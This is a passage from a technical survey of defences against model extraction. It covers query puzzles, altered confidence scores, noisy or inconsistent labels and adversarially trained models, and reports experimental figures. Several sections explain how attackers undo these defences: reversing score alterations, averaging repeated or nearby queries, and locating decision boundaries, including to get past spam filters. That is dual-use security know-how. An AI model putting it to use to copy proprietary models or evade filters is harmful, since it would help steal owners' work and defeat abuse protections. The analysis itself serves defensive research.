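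The table gives the total time in seconds before and after adding the puzzles. The honest client submits randomly chosen images of the kind the target was built for.

| Target and client | Queries | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, honest client | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 |
| Digits, unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 |
| House numbers, honest client | 24,000 | 833 | 859 |
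| House numbers, unrelated photographs | 24,000 | 833 | 33,413 |
| CIFAR-10, honest client | 9,000 | 148 | 182 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated photographs | 9,000 | 148 | 23,921 |
| CIFAR-10, generated images | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 |
| CIFAR-10, suitable images and MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 | 163 |

Honest clients waited 3% to 23% longer, well below the twofold increase Dziedzic and colleagues set as a limit. Attackers using unrelated photographs needed 40 to 289 times as long. The time for the attacker using generated images rose from about four days to 34.

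The puzzles added almost no work for the last attacker in the table, who had suitable images and used MixMatch, the method that also learns from unlabelled data. This attacker's copy reached 91.7% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.6%, while the copy made from 9,000 unrelated photographs reached only 64.0%. The puzzles therefore did least to stop the most effective attack. An honest client with unusual images might also have to do as much work as an attacker, and people with slower computers have to wait longer for the same answer.

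Dziedzic and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence. One attacker chose the queries on which its own model was most certain, which lowered the cost but usually produced a less accurate copy. Another knew the exact cost of every query, but this didn't help much because suitable images varied too little in cost.

Dziedzic and colleagues did not test an attacker with many accounts. They argue that the attacker would still have to solve puzzles on every account, but their formula makes splitting the queries worthwhile. An excess of 930 units on one account multiplies the puzzle time by about 1,040, while splitting it evenly across ten accounts only doubles the time on each. They suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately, regardless of who sends it, but left this for future work.

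## Does altering the confidence scores protect a model?

Monitors and puzzles do little against an attacker whose queries look ordinary, but an owner who cannot tell attackers from customers can alter the answers that everyone gets. The mildest way is to keep the predicted label and change only the confidence scores. This does not affect customers who need only the label, but an attacker who uses the scores to train a substitute model will be training it on misleading numbers.

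Suppose a classifier's scores for cat, dog and truck are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and the service returns (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The label is still "cat". Researchers usually measure the alteration by its total change, which adds up the differences:

|0.40 − 0.70| + |0.35 − 0.20| + |0.25 − 0.10| = 0.6.

The total can range from 0 to 2. The owner's budget, ε, is the largest total change allowed.

A substitute that matched the altered scores perfectly would still choose "cat", so the alteration harms substitutes only because they make errors in practice. With the true scores, cat and dog would tie only if the substitute put cat 0.25 too low and dog 0.25 too high, whereas errors of 0.025 are enough with the altered scores.

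### Rounding the scores or withholding them

Rounding to one decimal place is the simplest alteration, but it would leave scores of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) unchanged. Tang, Dai and colleagues (*ModelGuard*, 2024) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier by querying it with 50,000 photographs from another collection. The copy's accuracy was 87.32% with full scores and 86.91% with rounded ones. For a classifier of 200 bird species, rounding lowered the copy's accuracy from 71.28% to 63.27%.

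Returning only the label removes much more information, and it reduced the two copies' accuracy to 83.51% and 49.10%. An attacker can recover some of the lost information by submitting several slightly shifted or rotated versions of each image and averaging the labels. If seven of ten versions come back as "cat" and three as "dog", the average again shows that the animal looks a little like a dog. Averaging raised the copies' accuracy to 86.16% and 53.33%, but it required extra queries.

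Withholding the scores can also slow an attacker down. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, found that a copy trained on scores for 300 handwritten digits agreed with its target 97% of the time, while a copy trained on labels reached only 96% with 19,200 digits. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where training on labels took four times as many queries to reach the same agreement.

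### Scores with two possible originals

Lee and colleagues wanted to keep returning scores that customers could use but that attackers would have to discard. Their method, the reverse sigmoid, replaces the true score yⱼ for class j with

ŷⱼ = α · [ yⱼ − β · ( s(γ · s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½ ) ].

Here s is the logistic function and s⁻¹ turns a score back into log-odds. The constant β sets the size of the change, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The formula lowers high scores, raises low ones, and turns some different scores into the same value. With two classes, β = 1 and γ = 0.2, true scores of 75.6% and 99.9% both become 70.0%. If every altered score has two possible true scores, an answer with K classes could have come from as many as 2^K combinations of true scores.

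The researchers searched for the settings that distorted the scores least while lowering the copy's accuracy by at least 20%, rather than fixing a budget. After 19,200 queries, a copy of their CIFAR-10 model matched the original's predictions 40% of the time, compared with 82% without the defence. The defence also changed some labels, and the protected model's own accuracy fell from 75% to 73%.

Attackers who knew about the defence did badly when they used the scores. Building the same formula into the substitute gave 10% agreement, and training a small network to reverse the formula gave 22%. Training on the labels alone gave 78%, almost as much as with no defence.

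### Steering the substitute's training

Training changes the substitute's parameters in many small steps. For one query, the step is

d(y) = y₁∇ln q₁ + … + y_K∇ln q_K,

where q₁ to q_K are the substitute's own scores and ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to all its parameters. The target's scores y therefore determine the direction of the step. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, alter the scores to turn the step as far as possible from its true direction. Their method, MAD (maximising angular deviation), looks for the scores ŷ that maximise

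‖ d(ŷ)/‖d(ŷ)‖ − d(y)/‖d(y)‖ ‖²

within the budget. Dividing each step by its length leaves only its direction.

The owner cannot see the substitute, so MAD calculates the steps on a stand-in network with random parameters. It finds the class that would turn the step most if its score were 1, then mixes that class into the true scores until the change reaches the budget. If the class is "truck" and the budget is 0.6, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes about (0.47, 0.13, 0.40). A budget of 0.9 would give (0.35, 0.10, 0.55), which changes the label. A second version of MAD does not let the label change.

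The turns are moderate at practical budgets. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 1 and exact knowledge of the substitute's parameters, the average turn was 25°. A step turned that far still moves 91% as far in the original direction as an unturned step.

MAD's best-known results come from the version that can change labels. It cut the accuracy of a copied digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8% while lowering the target's accuracy by less than one percentage point. With a bird species classifier, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the target's fell by two points. The version that keeps the label also lowered the copies' accuracy by at least 20%, but only when the attacker trained on the scores. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who used just the labels recovered almost all the lost accuracy.

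MAD's changes to the scores for different queries can also cancel each other out. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) instead push every step towards one fixed direction z by maximising d(ŷ) · z within the budget. Each class k has a value, z · ∇ln qₖ, which measures how far its share of the score moves the step along z. Their method, GRAD², takes ε/2 from the classes with the lowest values and gives it to the class with the highest. They prove that no other change within the budget makes d(ŷ) · z larger. If "cat" has the lowest value and "dog" the highest, a budget of 0.6 turns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) into (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), so GRAD² can change labels as well.

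Small changes to the confidence scores gave little protection. On CIFAR-10, against an attacker with suitable photographs, the copy's accuracy was 91.0% without the defence, 89.9% with an average total change of 0.2, and 84.5% with 0.5. For bird species, the corresponding figures were 59.7%, 55.4% and 44.4%. Attackers who trained on the labels alone usually got a worse copy, because some of the labels were now false, but they did better against the largest changes. The test also favoured the owner, who trained the stand-in network on the attacker's own queries. A real owner would have to identify and collect those queries before answering them.

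Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, try to reverse the step completely. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a step moves the substitute's raw class values in proportion to y − q, the gap between the target's scores and its own. If the service returns

ŷ = 2q − y,

the gap becomes ŷ − q = q − y, which is exactly the opposite. Suppose the target's scores are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the substitute's are (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The service returns (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), so the substitute lowers its score for "cat" when it should raise it. To estimate q, the owner averages the scores of several models, each trained on part of the original data. If the formula gives a negative score, the system uses the valid set of scores whose direction is closest.

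QUEEN, which has no fixed budget, estimates how much of each class's typical region a client's queries have covered and starts reversing answers when the share passes a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained directly on the answers reached 10.00% accuracy, no better than chance, compared with 87.42% without the defence. Training on labels alone raised the copy's accuracy to 81.17%, and an attack that estimated the original scores raised it to 84.24%. The defence also lowered the target's accuracy from 92.74% to 90.01%, so honest customers got over a third more wrong answers.

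### Giving different inputs the same answer

ModelGuard has two versions, both of which keep the label and limit the total change for every answer. The first, ModelGuard-W, minimises

ŷ₁ ln y₁ + … + ŷ_K ln y_K,

which moves weight from the likeliest class to the least likely. With a budget of 0.6, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes roughly (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), with "cat" just ahead. This assumes that the attacker will take the scores at face value.

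The second version, ModelGuard-S, assumes that the attacker will try to work out the true scores. It keeps an ordered list of reference answers for each label and handles a new query as follows:

1. Calculate the true scores and find the list for the winning class.
2. If no reference answer on the list is within the budget, add the true scores to the end of the list.
3. Return the first reference answer that is within the budget.

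Suppose the budget is 0.6 and the first cat picture scores (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The service returns those scores and stores them. A later picture that scores (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) is exactly 0.6 away, so it gets the stored answer, and so does one that scores (0.55, 0.25, 0.20). An attacker cannot tell the three apart. The order of the list ensures that the same image always gets the same answer. If the service returned the nearest reference answer instead, the answer could change as the list grew, and the change would show that the true scores lay near the border between two reference answers.

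Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well anyone can recover the true scores. Let Y be the true scores for N queries and C classes, Ŷ the returned scores and Ỹ the attacker's reconstruction. Then

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp( 2h(Y | Ŷ) / NC ).

The left side is the expected squared error. On the right, h is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the true scores remain after the attacker has seen the altered ones. (Strictly, the calculation should use C − 1 scores per query, since the last one follows from the others.)

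Suppose the returned answer shows only that the true value of a single score is in a range 0.3 wide, with every value in that range equally likely. Then h = ln 0.3, and the lower bound on the typical error is 0.073. Guessing the middle of the range gives a typical error of 0.087, so the bound is fairly close in this case. If an attacker can reverse an alteration exactly, no uncertainty remains and the bound falls to zero.

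The bound applies to any recovery method, including future ones. But it concerns the scores, so it does not limit the accuracy of a substitute trained on the labels. *Model Privacy*, a more general theory from 2025, also analyses how well an owner can protect a model against unknown attackers while keeping its answers useful.

### Learning to undo the alteration

*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that learns to restore the original scores. The attacker trains small models and runs the suspected defence on them to produce pairs of true and altered scores. Another network learns from these pairs to convert altered scores back to true ones, and the attacker uses it to restore the target's scores before training the substitute. D-DAE also includes classifiers that identify which defence the target is using.

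Tang and colleagues built a stronger attack, in which the attacker applies the defence to many possible sets of true scores and stores the results. When the target returns an answer, the attacker looks up all the sets of true scores that would have produced it and averages them. The table gives the accuracy of the copies, first for an attacker who treats the returned scores as the true ones and then for the best attack tested. Every defence kept the label and changed the scores by a total of at most about 1, except when the service returned only labels. The target models were 93.70% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 82.19% accurate on birds.

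| Defence | CIFAR-10, face value | CIFAR-10, best attack | Birds, face value | Birds, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.32% | 87.86% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| Rounding | 86.91% | 87.37% | 63.27% | 66.33% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 84.86% | 86.58% | 57.71% | 71.35% |
| MAD | 83.61% | 87.20% | 49.90% | 71.16% |
| ModelGuard-W | 75.06% | 85.63% | 32.14% | 67.69% |
| ModelGuard-S | 84.11% | 85.36% | 52.97% | 55.56% |
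| Label only | 83.51% | 86.16% | 49.10% | 53.33% |

On the bird data, recovery removed all the effect of the reverse sigmoid and MAD, and most of the effect of ModelGuard-W. It barely helped against ModelGuard-S, as the theory predicts.

To keep the lookup attack's search manageable, Tang and colleagues drew the candidate scores from near the true ones, which a real attacker would not know. The original version of D-DAE did not use this shortcut. It raised the copy of the bird classifier from 49.90% to 60.94% against MAD, but did worse than no recovery against ModelGuard-W. The best-attack figures for those defences therefore show what a very well-informed attacker might achieve.

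### What labels alone allow

An attacker can get past these defences without recovering the original scores. If a defence doesn't change which class scores highest, the attacker can take that class as the label and ignore the scores. Such a defence therefore can't protect a model better than returning the label alone.

The table seems to contradict this, because the best copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier was slightly less accurate under ModelGuard-S (85.36%) than under the label-only defence (86.16%). The difference arises because the attack that produced the 86.16% copy averaged labels over several versions of each image, while the same attack on ModelGuard-S averaged the altered scores. An attacker could have converted ModelGuard-S's scores to labels first and reached 86.16% there too.

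The most that altering the scores can gain is thus the gap between the best copy made with full scores and the best made with labels alone. In these tests, that gap was 1.7 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 4.8 for CIFAR-100, 7.2 for 256 kinds of object and 18.0 for bird species. Tang and colleagues therefore conclude that no label-preserving defence effectively protects the CIFAR-10 model. The number of classes probably explains much of this variation. Fifty thousand labels give an average of 5,000 examples per class when there are ten classes, but only 250 when there are 200 species.

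Attackers with few real images depend more on confidence scores. When Tang and colleagues' attacker started with 1,000 images and made the rest by altering them, receiving only labels instead of scores reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy from 75.50% to 62.55%. More ambitious attacks can still work without scores, since researchers have recovered the exact parameters of small networks from labels alone.

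### Altered answers for suspicious queries

Model-Guardian, the 2025 system that detects generated images, returns altered scores only for queries it flags. Yang and colleagues add the same number r to each of the K scores and rescale them:

ŷₖ = (yₖ + r) / (1 + Kr).

With r = 0.5, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.48, 0.28, 0.24). The order of the classes never changes.

They also tested this alteration without the detector, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.54% accuracy. The attackers used generated images and up to 20 million queries.

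| Attack | Copy's accuracy, true scores | Copy's accuracy, altered scores |
|---|---|---|
| DaST | 35.18% | 15.88% |
| MAZE | 45.60% | 26.36% |
| DFME | 88.10% | 53.53% |
| DFMS | 91.24% | 62.07% |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02% | 61.15% |
| Dual Student | 91.36% | 57.56% |
| QUDA | 86.94% | 53.03% |

Those are large reductions, but they depend on the attacker not reacting. Anyone who knows r can reverse the formula exactly:

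yₖ = ŷₖ(1 + Kr) − r.

In the example, 0.48 × 2.5 − 0.5 gives back 0.70. An attacker who doesn't know r can estimate it from the lowest scores. With ten classes, a confident classifier gives most of them a score near zero, which the formula raises to 0.5/6, or about 8.3%. If no score falls below 8.3%, the attacker can infer that the service has altered the answers and that r is 0.5. By Tang and colleagues' measure, the alteration leaves no uncertainty.

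Yang and colleagues did not test a recovery attack, and every attacker in their experiments received scores. DFMS was designed to work with labels alone, so an attacker using it could ignore the scores, and altering them would make no difference.

The detector, which cuts off clients who send too many suspicious queries, provides most of the full system's protection. With both the detector and the altered scores in place, the copies reached between 10.63% and 14.93%. When the researchers removed the altered scores but kept the detector in five of the attacks, the copies improved by only three to five percentage points.

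### What honest customers lose

Many customers use the scores to decide how far to trust an answer, so the scores should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.70 are right. Suppose a customer accepts labels that score above 0.60 and sends the rest to a person. If 1,000 images have calibrated scores of 0.70, the customer accepts all the labels, and about 700 are right. If the service alters those scores to 0.40, the customer sends all 1,000 to a person.

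Merging different scores into one does more lasting damage than shifting them. In the reverse sigmoid example, a returned score of 70% could mean a one-in-four or a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Customers with their own labelled images could measure how often the model is right at each returned score and correct the scores on average, but they still couldn't separate the answers that the defence had merged.

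The experiments did not measure calibration, but some of the distortions they measured were severe. On handwritten digits, the reverse sigmoid changed each of the ten scores by 0.17 on average, a total change of 1.7 per image. If a classifier is completely certain of a digit, the largest total change that keeps the label is 1.8, which makes all ten scores equal. Mazeika and colleagues argue that such a method can appear harmless because it preserves accuracy, even though it destroys most of the information in the scores. They also object to withholding scores, because it deprives honest users of useful information and makes models harder for outsiders to examine.

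Tang and colleagues measured how much altering the scores harms one practical use, recognising images of a kind the model was never trained on. Such images usually get lower top scores than familiar ones. The researchers calculated the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Under ModelGuard-S it stayed at 0.8 or above for budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases at 0.7 or above for budgets up to 1.5. Returning only labels reduced it to exactly 0.5. Customers can therefore still use ModelGuard-S's scores to recognise unfamiliar images, which they can't do with labels alone, and the protection is similar. Zhao and colleagues still regard the balance between protection and performance as unresolved, especially where a model must be both secure and accurate.

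Model-Guardian alters the confidence scores only for queries it flags as suspicious, so most customers are unaffected, but those whose images it flags by mistake also get altered scores. With r = 0.5 and ten classes, a score that should have been 100% would be returned to them as 25%.

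## Does giving wrong or inconsistent labels protect a model?

Altering only the confidence scores protects a model no better than returning the label alone. For more protection, the owner has to return some wrong labels. These also mislead honest customers, so the defence is worthwhile only if it damages the attacker's copy more than it damages the service.

### Random answers and repeated queries

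Suppose a filter returns the right label with probability 0.8 and draws afresh for every query. An attacker who sends the same message five times and takes the majority answer will be right with probability

10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

Fifteen repeats raise this to 99.6%, while an honest customer who asks once still gets a wrong answer 20% of the time. A live spam filter would do worse, because a spammer needs only one acceptance. A message the filter should reject would get through at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

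Customers lose less if the owner randomises only the doubtful answers. Sethi and colleagues tested this in 2018 on their ensemble of 50 linear models. The service used the share of votes as a probability, so if 40 of the 50 models voted "legitimate", it returned that label 80% of the time. On five data sets, this cut the evasion rate of the Anchor Points attack by an average of 22.9% when the attacker trusted each answer. When the attacker instead sent every probe five times and counted it as legitimate only if all five answers were "legitimate", the evasion rate came within 5.1% of the rate against the same ensemble without randomisation.

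Repeating the probes worked because it removed the doubtful ones. A probe with 80% of the votes passes all five tests only 33% of the time, while one with 99% passes 95% of the time. Nearly all the models agree on the probes that remain, and these tend to lie closest to the legitimate data. The attacker could not have identified them from a plain majority vote. By sending one probe 100 times, an attacker could estimate its share of the votes to within about four percentage points, which gives a confidence score that the service was not meant to return.

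Heavier noise makes repeats far more expensive. Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026), in *ADAGE*, increase the noise as a customer explores more of the model. Their defence protects graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, such as research papers that share an author. The owner divides the training data into communities of closely linked items and records the share τ of communities that each account's queries have reached. The service then swaps the predicted label for a randomly chosen one with probability

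ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(10(1 − 2τ))).

The service swaps about one in 3,000 labels for an account that has reached a tenth of the communities, half the labels for one that has reached half of them, and 98% for one that has reached 70%. If there are three classes, the randomly chosen replacement is the true label a third of the time. At 70%, the service therefore returns the true label 34.5% of the time and each wrong label 32.7% of the time. An attacker would need thousands of repeats to tell which label is most frequent.

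On a network of research papers with three classes, the defence reduced a copy's accuracy from 88.5% to 36.9%. Customers who asked only about one community still got 87% to 89% accuracy, compared with 90% from the undefended model. Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who repeated every query and averaged the answers. Up to 200 repeats barely improved the copy, but 1,000 improved it more. When the service returned embeddings (lists of numbers describing each item) with random noise added, the copy's accuracy after 2,000 repeats was still about 14% below that of a copy of the undefended model. The largest attack used 226 items, so repeating each one 2,000 times would take 452,000 queries.

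An attacker who knew the communities could also avoid the noise by staying within a few of them. In the test on embeddings, a copy made this way reached 55.2%, compared with 87.3% without the defence. The defence also affects honest customers with wide interests, who get as much noise as an attacker. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such customers to be rare.

### One answer for each input

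If the owner's service always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker can't correct a wrong answer by sending that input again. The service can do this by storing its answers or by calculating the random choice from the input and a secret key.

This does not protect against nearby queries. An image with one pixel slightly brightened is a new input, so the service makes a new random choice, but the true label is almost always the same. The attacker can send five such variants and take the majority label, as before.

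Training a substitute has the same effect without deliberate repetition. Suppose a filter has one feature between 0 and 1 and rejects values above 0.4. The attacker submits 1,000 evenly spaced values, and 20% of the answers are permanently wrong. The attacker then looks for the threshold that contradicts the fewest answers. The service correctly rejects about 16 of the 20 values between 0.40 and 0.42, so a threshold of 0.42 would contradict about 16 answers in that range, while 0.40 would contradict about four. The best-fitting threshold will therefore usually be within a few thousandths of 0.4.

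*Preventing reverse engineering of black-box classifiers* (Eidem and Jacobson, 2018) instead proposes returning a "near-true" label for a small fraction of queries. A service might, for example, call a husky a malamute. This would mislead customers less than a random label, but it would also degrade a copy less, because the copy would still learn that the animal is a large northern dog.

### Noise near the boundary

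Attackers often send their queries close to the decision boundary, while ordinary inputs are mostly further away. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, therefore falsify labels only within a distance Δ of the boundary. To check whether a query is in this zone, the service raises and lowers each feature by Δ in turn and sees whether the model's label changes. If it does, the service keeps the true label with probability

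p = ½ + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and otherwise returns the opposite one. It stores the answer in case the same query comes again. With ε = 0.01, p is 0.535, so the answers in the zone are little better than coin tosses. With ε = 0.64, the service keeps the true label 78% of the time.

The formula is based on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what an output reveals about a secret. The secret here is whether two inputs in the zone have the same true label. If an attacker starts with even odds that the labels match, the odds must stay between e^−ε and e^ε after any two answers. With ε = 0.01, getting the same answer twice raises the probability of a match from 50% to only 50.25%.

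Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker therefore cannot locate the boundary within the zone, however many queries they send. But the formula limits only what two answers reveal, and an attacker can combine many more. The service makes a separate random choice for each distinct input. If an attacker sends 1,000 slightly different inputs from nearly the same spot in the zone, all on the same side of the boundary, the majority answer will be the true label almost 99% of the time.

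The noise can also reveal the boundary's position. If the boundary is at 0.4 and Δ is 0.125, the answers are consistent below 0.275 and above 0.525 but erratic in between. An attacker who finds the two edges of the erratic range can infer that the boundary is halfway between them.

The experiments tested a different attack from these two, in which the attacker chose queries by bisection and trained a copy on the answers. They used one data set of edible and poisonous mushrooms and another of people's incomes. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the defence lowered the copies' fidelity near the boundary by up to 12%. Zheng and colleagues also tried flipping labels at random everywhere, at a rate chosen to give the same overall fidelity. In the one comparison they report, this protected the boundary region 5% to 7% less well.

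This protection affected many answers. After 20,000 queries, the share of correct answers was above 80% in three of the four tests and lower in the fourth. Ordinary customers would probably get fewer wrong answers than in these tests, since fewer of their inputs fall in the zone. But the inputs that do fall there are borderline cases, such as a mushroom that looks neither clearly edible nor clearly poisonous, and customers may need the model's help most with these.

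### False answers to unusual inputs

Other defences give false answers to inputs that don't resemble the model's training data. Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced one such defence, adaptive misinformation, in 2020. As Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) describe it, the owner trains a second model to perform badly on the task, and the service uses that model's answer whenever the real model is not confident. An attacker who sends unrelated photographs should get many of these answers, while customers with ordinary inputs should get few.

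Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, achieve a similar effect without a deliberately bad model. They train several networks to give the correct label for familiar images but different answers for unrelated ones. The training loss is

average cross-entropy on familiar images + λ · ln Σ exp(cos(yₐ, y_b)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of networks. The cosine is close to 1 when two networks give an unrelated image similar scores, so training pushes those scores apart. The constant λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy.

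Here only one network in the ensemble answers each query, and the input determines which one, whereas all members examine each input when an ensemble serves as an alarm. Two unrelated photographs that look somewhat alike may go to different networks and get very different answers. A substitute trained on these answers has to fit abrupt changes between similar inputs, and what it learns carries over poorly to familiar images.

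The owner must keep the method of choosing a network secret, because an attacker who could send each image to every network could average the answers and smooth out the jumps. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore make the choice with a small extra network trained on a different, secret classification task. Its output rarely changes when an attacker rotates an image slightly or alters its contrast, so the altered image usually goes to the same network as the original. This protects better against nearby queries than storing an answer for each exact input.

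The table shows the accuracy of copies trained on confidence scores from at most 50,000 queries. One attacker sent images from a different collection, and the other started with a few real images and repeatedly altered them, as Papernot and colleagues did.

| Target's task | Other images, no defence | Other images, defended | Altered real images, no defence | Altered real images, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
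| Digits | 90.18% | 51.34% | 88.48% | 79.04% |
| Clothing | 34.76% | 15.28% | 73.28% | 72.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39% | 68.50% | 22.03% | 22.01% |

The defence lowered the service's accuracy by less than half a percentage point on every task. It worked well against attackers who used images from other collections, but on clothing it barely affected the attacker who used altered real images. (On CIFAR-10, that attack failed even without the defence.) The weak effect on clothing is to be expected because the owner trained the networks to agree on realistic images, so an attacker who can find suitable photographs avoids most of the false answers.

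### Protection against ordinary-looking queries

MISLEADER, the 2025 defence by Cheng and colleagues, is meant to work even if the attacker's queries look ordinary. The owner replaces the original model f with a new model d, trained against a simulated attacker's copy s:

min over d, max over s of E[ L(f(x), d(x)) ] − λ · E[ L(s(x′), d(x′)) ].

The first term is how much the new model's answers differ from the original's on real training images x, and the second is how much the copy's answers differ from the new model's. The owner makes the images x′, which stand in for the attacker's queries, by cropping, flipping, distorting or recolouring the training images. The copy keeps learning to imitate the new model, while the new model learns to be harder to imitate and to keep its answers close to the original's on real images.

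The owner trains three such models with different architectures and averages their scores. Cheng and colleagues found that a copy was most accurate when its architecture matched that of the model it imitated, so averaging leaves the attacker no single architecture to match. The answers contain no random noise, so the attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query.

The table gives the accuracy of 18-layer copies made with generated images. These attacks used between 8 million and 200 million queries.

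| Target's task and returned answers | No defence | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scores | 87.36% | 40.70% |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 84.67% | 71.04% |
| CIFAR-100, scores | 58.72% | 15.28% |
| CIFAR-100, labels only | 72.57% | 55.82% |

The copies made from labels lost far less accuracy than those made from scores. With the two other copy architectures included, the loss from labels was 8 to 14 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 17 on CIFAR-100, which is still substantial. The defense did not reduce accuracy for honest customers. The defended service was slightly more accurate than the original model, at 95.46% compared with 94.91% on CIFAR-10, probably because it averaged three models.

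However, generated images are unlike ordinary photographs, so these figures do not test the defence's central claim. Cheng and colleagues also tried the Knockoff Nets attack with photographs similar to the training data, and report that MISLEADER beat other defences by more than five points in many cases. That comparison does not show how much of the target's accuracy the copies still reached. They leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

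An attacker could adapt by sending more realistic images, such as the Stable Diffusion pictures that Oliynyk and colleagues used. MISLEADER's answers to such images might be nearly as useful as the original model's, because the owner trains MISLEADER to classify realistic images correctly.

### Weighing the owner's loss against the attacker's error

These defences are hard to compare because each degrades the service by a different amount. Wang, Yang and Ding propose a common measure in a framework they call Model Privacy. The service returns f(xᵢ) + eᵢ for query xᵢ, where f is the true model and eᵢ is the alteration. The owner's utility loss is the average harm to honest answers, such as the average of eᵢ². The privacy level is the error that remains in the attacker's copy after n queries, if the attacker uses the best available method and the model is the hardest one for that method to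 copy. Wang, Yang and Ding compare only defences with the same utility loss, and prefer the one with the higher privacy level.

Independent noise does badly on this measure because it averages out. An attacker can estimate a smooth function of one variable by averaging the answers to nearby queries. With independent noise, multiplying the number of queries by 1,000 divides the attacker's squared error by about 100. If the owner instead adds the same constant to every answer, averaging cannot remove it, so the error never falls below that constant. For this kind of attacker, Wang and colleagues prove that no other defence with the same utility loss does better than the constant by more than a fixed factor.

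Correlated noise lies between these two. If the correlation between two alterations falls off only as k^−γ when they are k queries apart, the variance of the noise after averaging n answers shrinks as n^−γ, instead of 1/n as it does for independent noise. With γ = 0.25 and 10,000 queries, it falls to roughly a tenth of its original value instead of a ten-thousandth.

An owner who knows the attacker's method can make the attacker's copy even less accurate. If the attacker fits polynomials, the owner can add noise shaped like a polynomial of higher degree than the target. The attacker then chooses too high a degree and gets a curve that fits the answers but makes large errors elsewhere. In a simulation with a quadratic target, the attacker recovered the target exactly from 20 queries when there was no defence. This noise was the only defence that raised the attacker's error above the owner's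 utility loss. But the noise in the main comparison was about as strong as the signal, which few customers would accept. Real owners also rarely know which method an attacker will use.

Wang and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, a model that detects hate speech. The owner had trained it on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labelled normal or toxic. The attacker bought the model's answers for 1,000 to 5,000 sentences, used a public language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on the results. If human labels and queries each cost one cent, the original training data would have cost over $1,000. The attacker could make a copy with 90% of the original's performance for $10 using sentences from the same collection as the owner's, or for about $50 using sentences from another collection.

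Neither shuffling some of the scores at random nor the score-altering method of Lee and colleagues did much to hinder the attacker. Adaptive misinformation had a limited effect, especially when the attacker used sentences from the owner's collection or sent many queries. Wang and colleagues' own defence, Misleading Shift, worked best. It finds the most common class among a customer's queries, adds a constant δ to the logarithm of that class's score, and rescales the scores. If most of the queries are normal and δ = 2, a sentence that should score 20% normal and 80% toxic comes back as 65% normal. Copies trained on these answers labelled almost everything normal and detected very little hate speech.

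This result depends on the attacker trusting the answers as given. Anyone who knows δ can subtract it and recover the original scores exactly. An attacker who doesn't know δ but has a few sentences with known labels could notice that the copy labels nearly everything normal, then lower its threshold until it classifies those sentences correctly. The theory does not cover this because it assumes the attacker knows nothing about the model beyond its answers. The shift would also harm an honest moderator, since most comments on an ordinary site are normal and some of the toxic ones would be hidden.

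### Why a useful model must leak

A service that labels its customers' inputs correctly will also label the attacker's correctly if the attacker sends the same kind of inputs. This follows from Chandrasekaran and colleagues' view of extraction as active learning. It is possible to put a limit on how much wrong labels can help. Let f be the true model, a the service's altered answers and g the attacker's copy, and suppose that each input always gets the same answer. The copy can disagree with the true model only where it fails to match the service's answer or where that answer is false, so

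Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ Pr[g(x) ≠ a(x)] + Pr[a(x) ≠ f(x)].

The last term is the share of honest customers' answers that are wrong. If 5% of their answers are wrong and the copy matches 90% of the service's answers, the copy agrees with the true model at least 85% of the time. A copy that matches the service perfectly disagrees with the true model no more often than the customers' answers do.

Wang and colleagues' results for linear classifiers that return only labels agree with this. Without a defence, the attacker's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries. If the owner flips each label independently with a fixed probability below one half, the rate stays the same and the attacker only needs a constant multiple of the queries. Shifting the decision boundary is more effective, because the attacker learns the shifted boundary and keeps an error comparable to the share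 of answers that the shift made wrong. But the attacker's loss of accuracy is only of the same order as the customers'.

The owner can harm the attacker more than the customers only by making the service's answers hard to imitate, which increases the first term on the right. The ensemble of diverse networks does this for unrelated photographs, and MISLEADER tries to do it more generally. For most practical classifiers, though, an attacker with enough ordinary inputs can make that term small.

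The inequality is an average over ordinary inputs, so an owner can still concentrate false answers where an attacker most wants true ones. BDPL does this near the decision boundary. This may hinder a thief who wants the original model, but a spammer wants to know what the deployed filter accepts. If the filter acts on its altered labels, a message it wrongly accepts still reaches the inbox.

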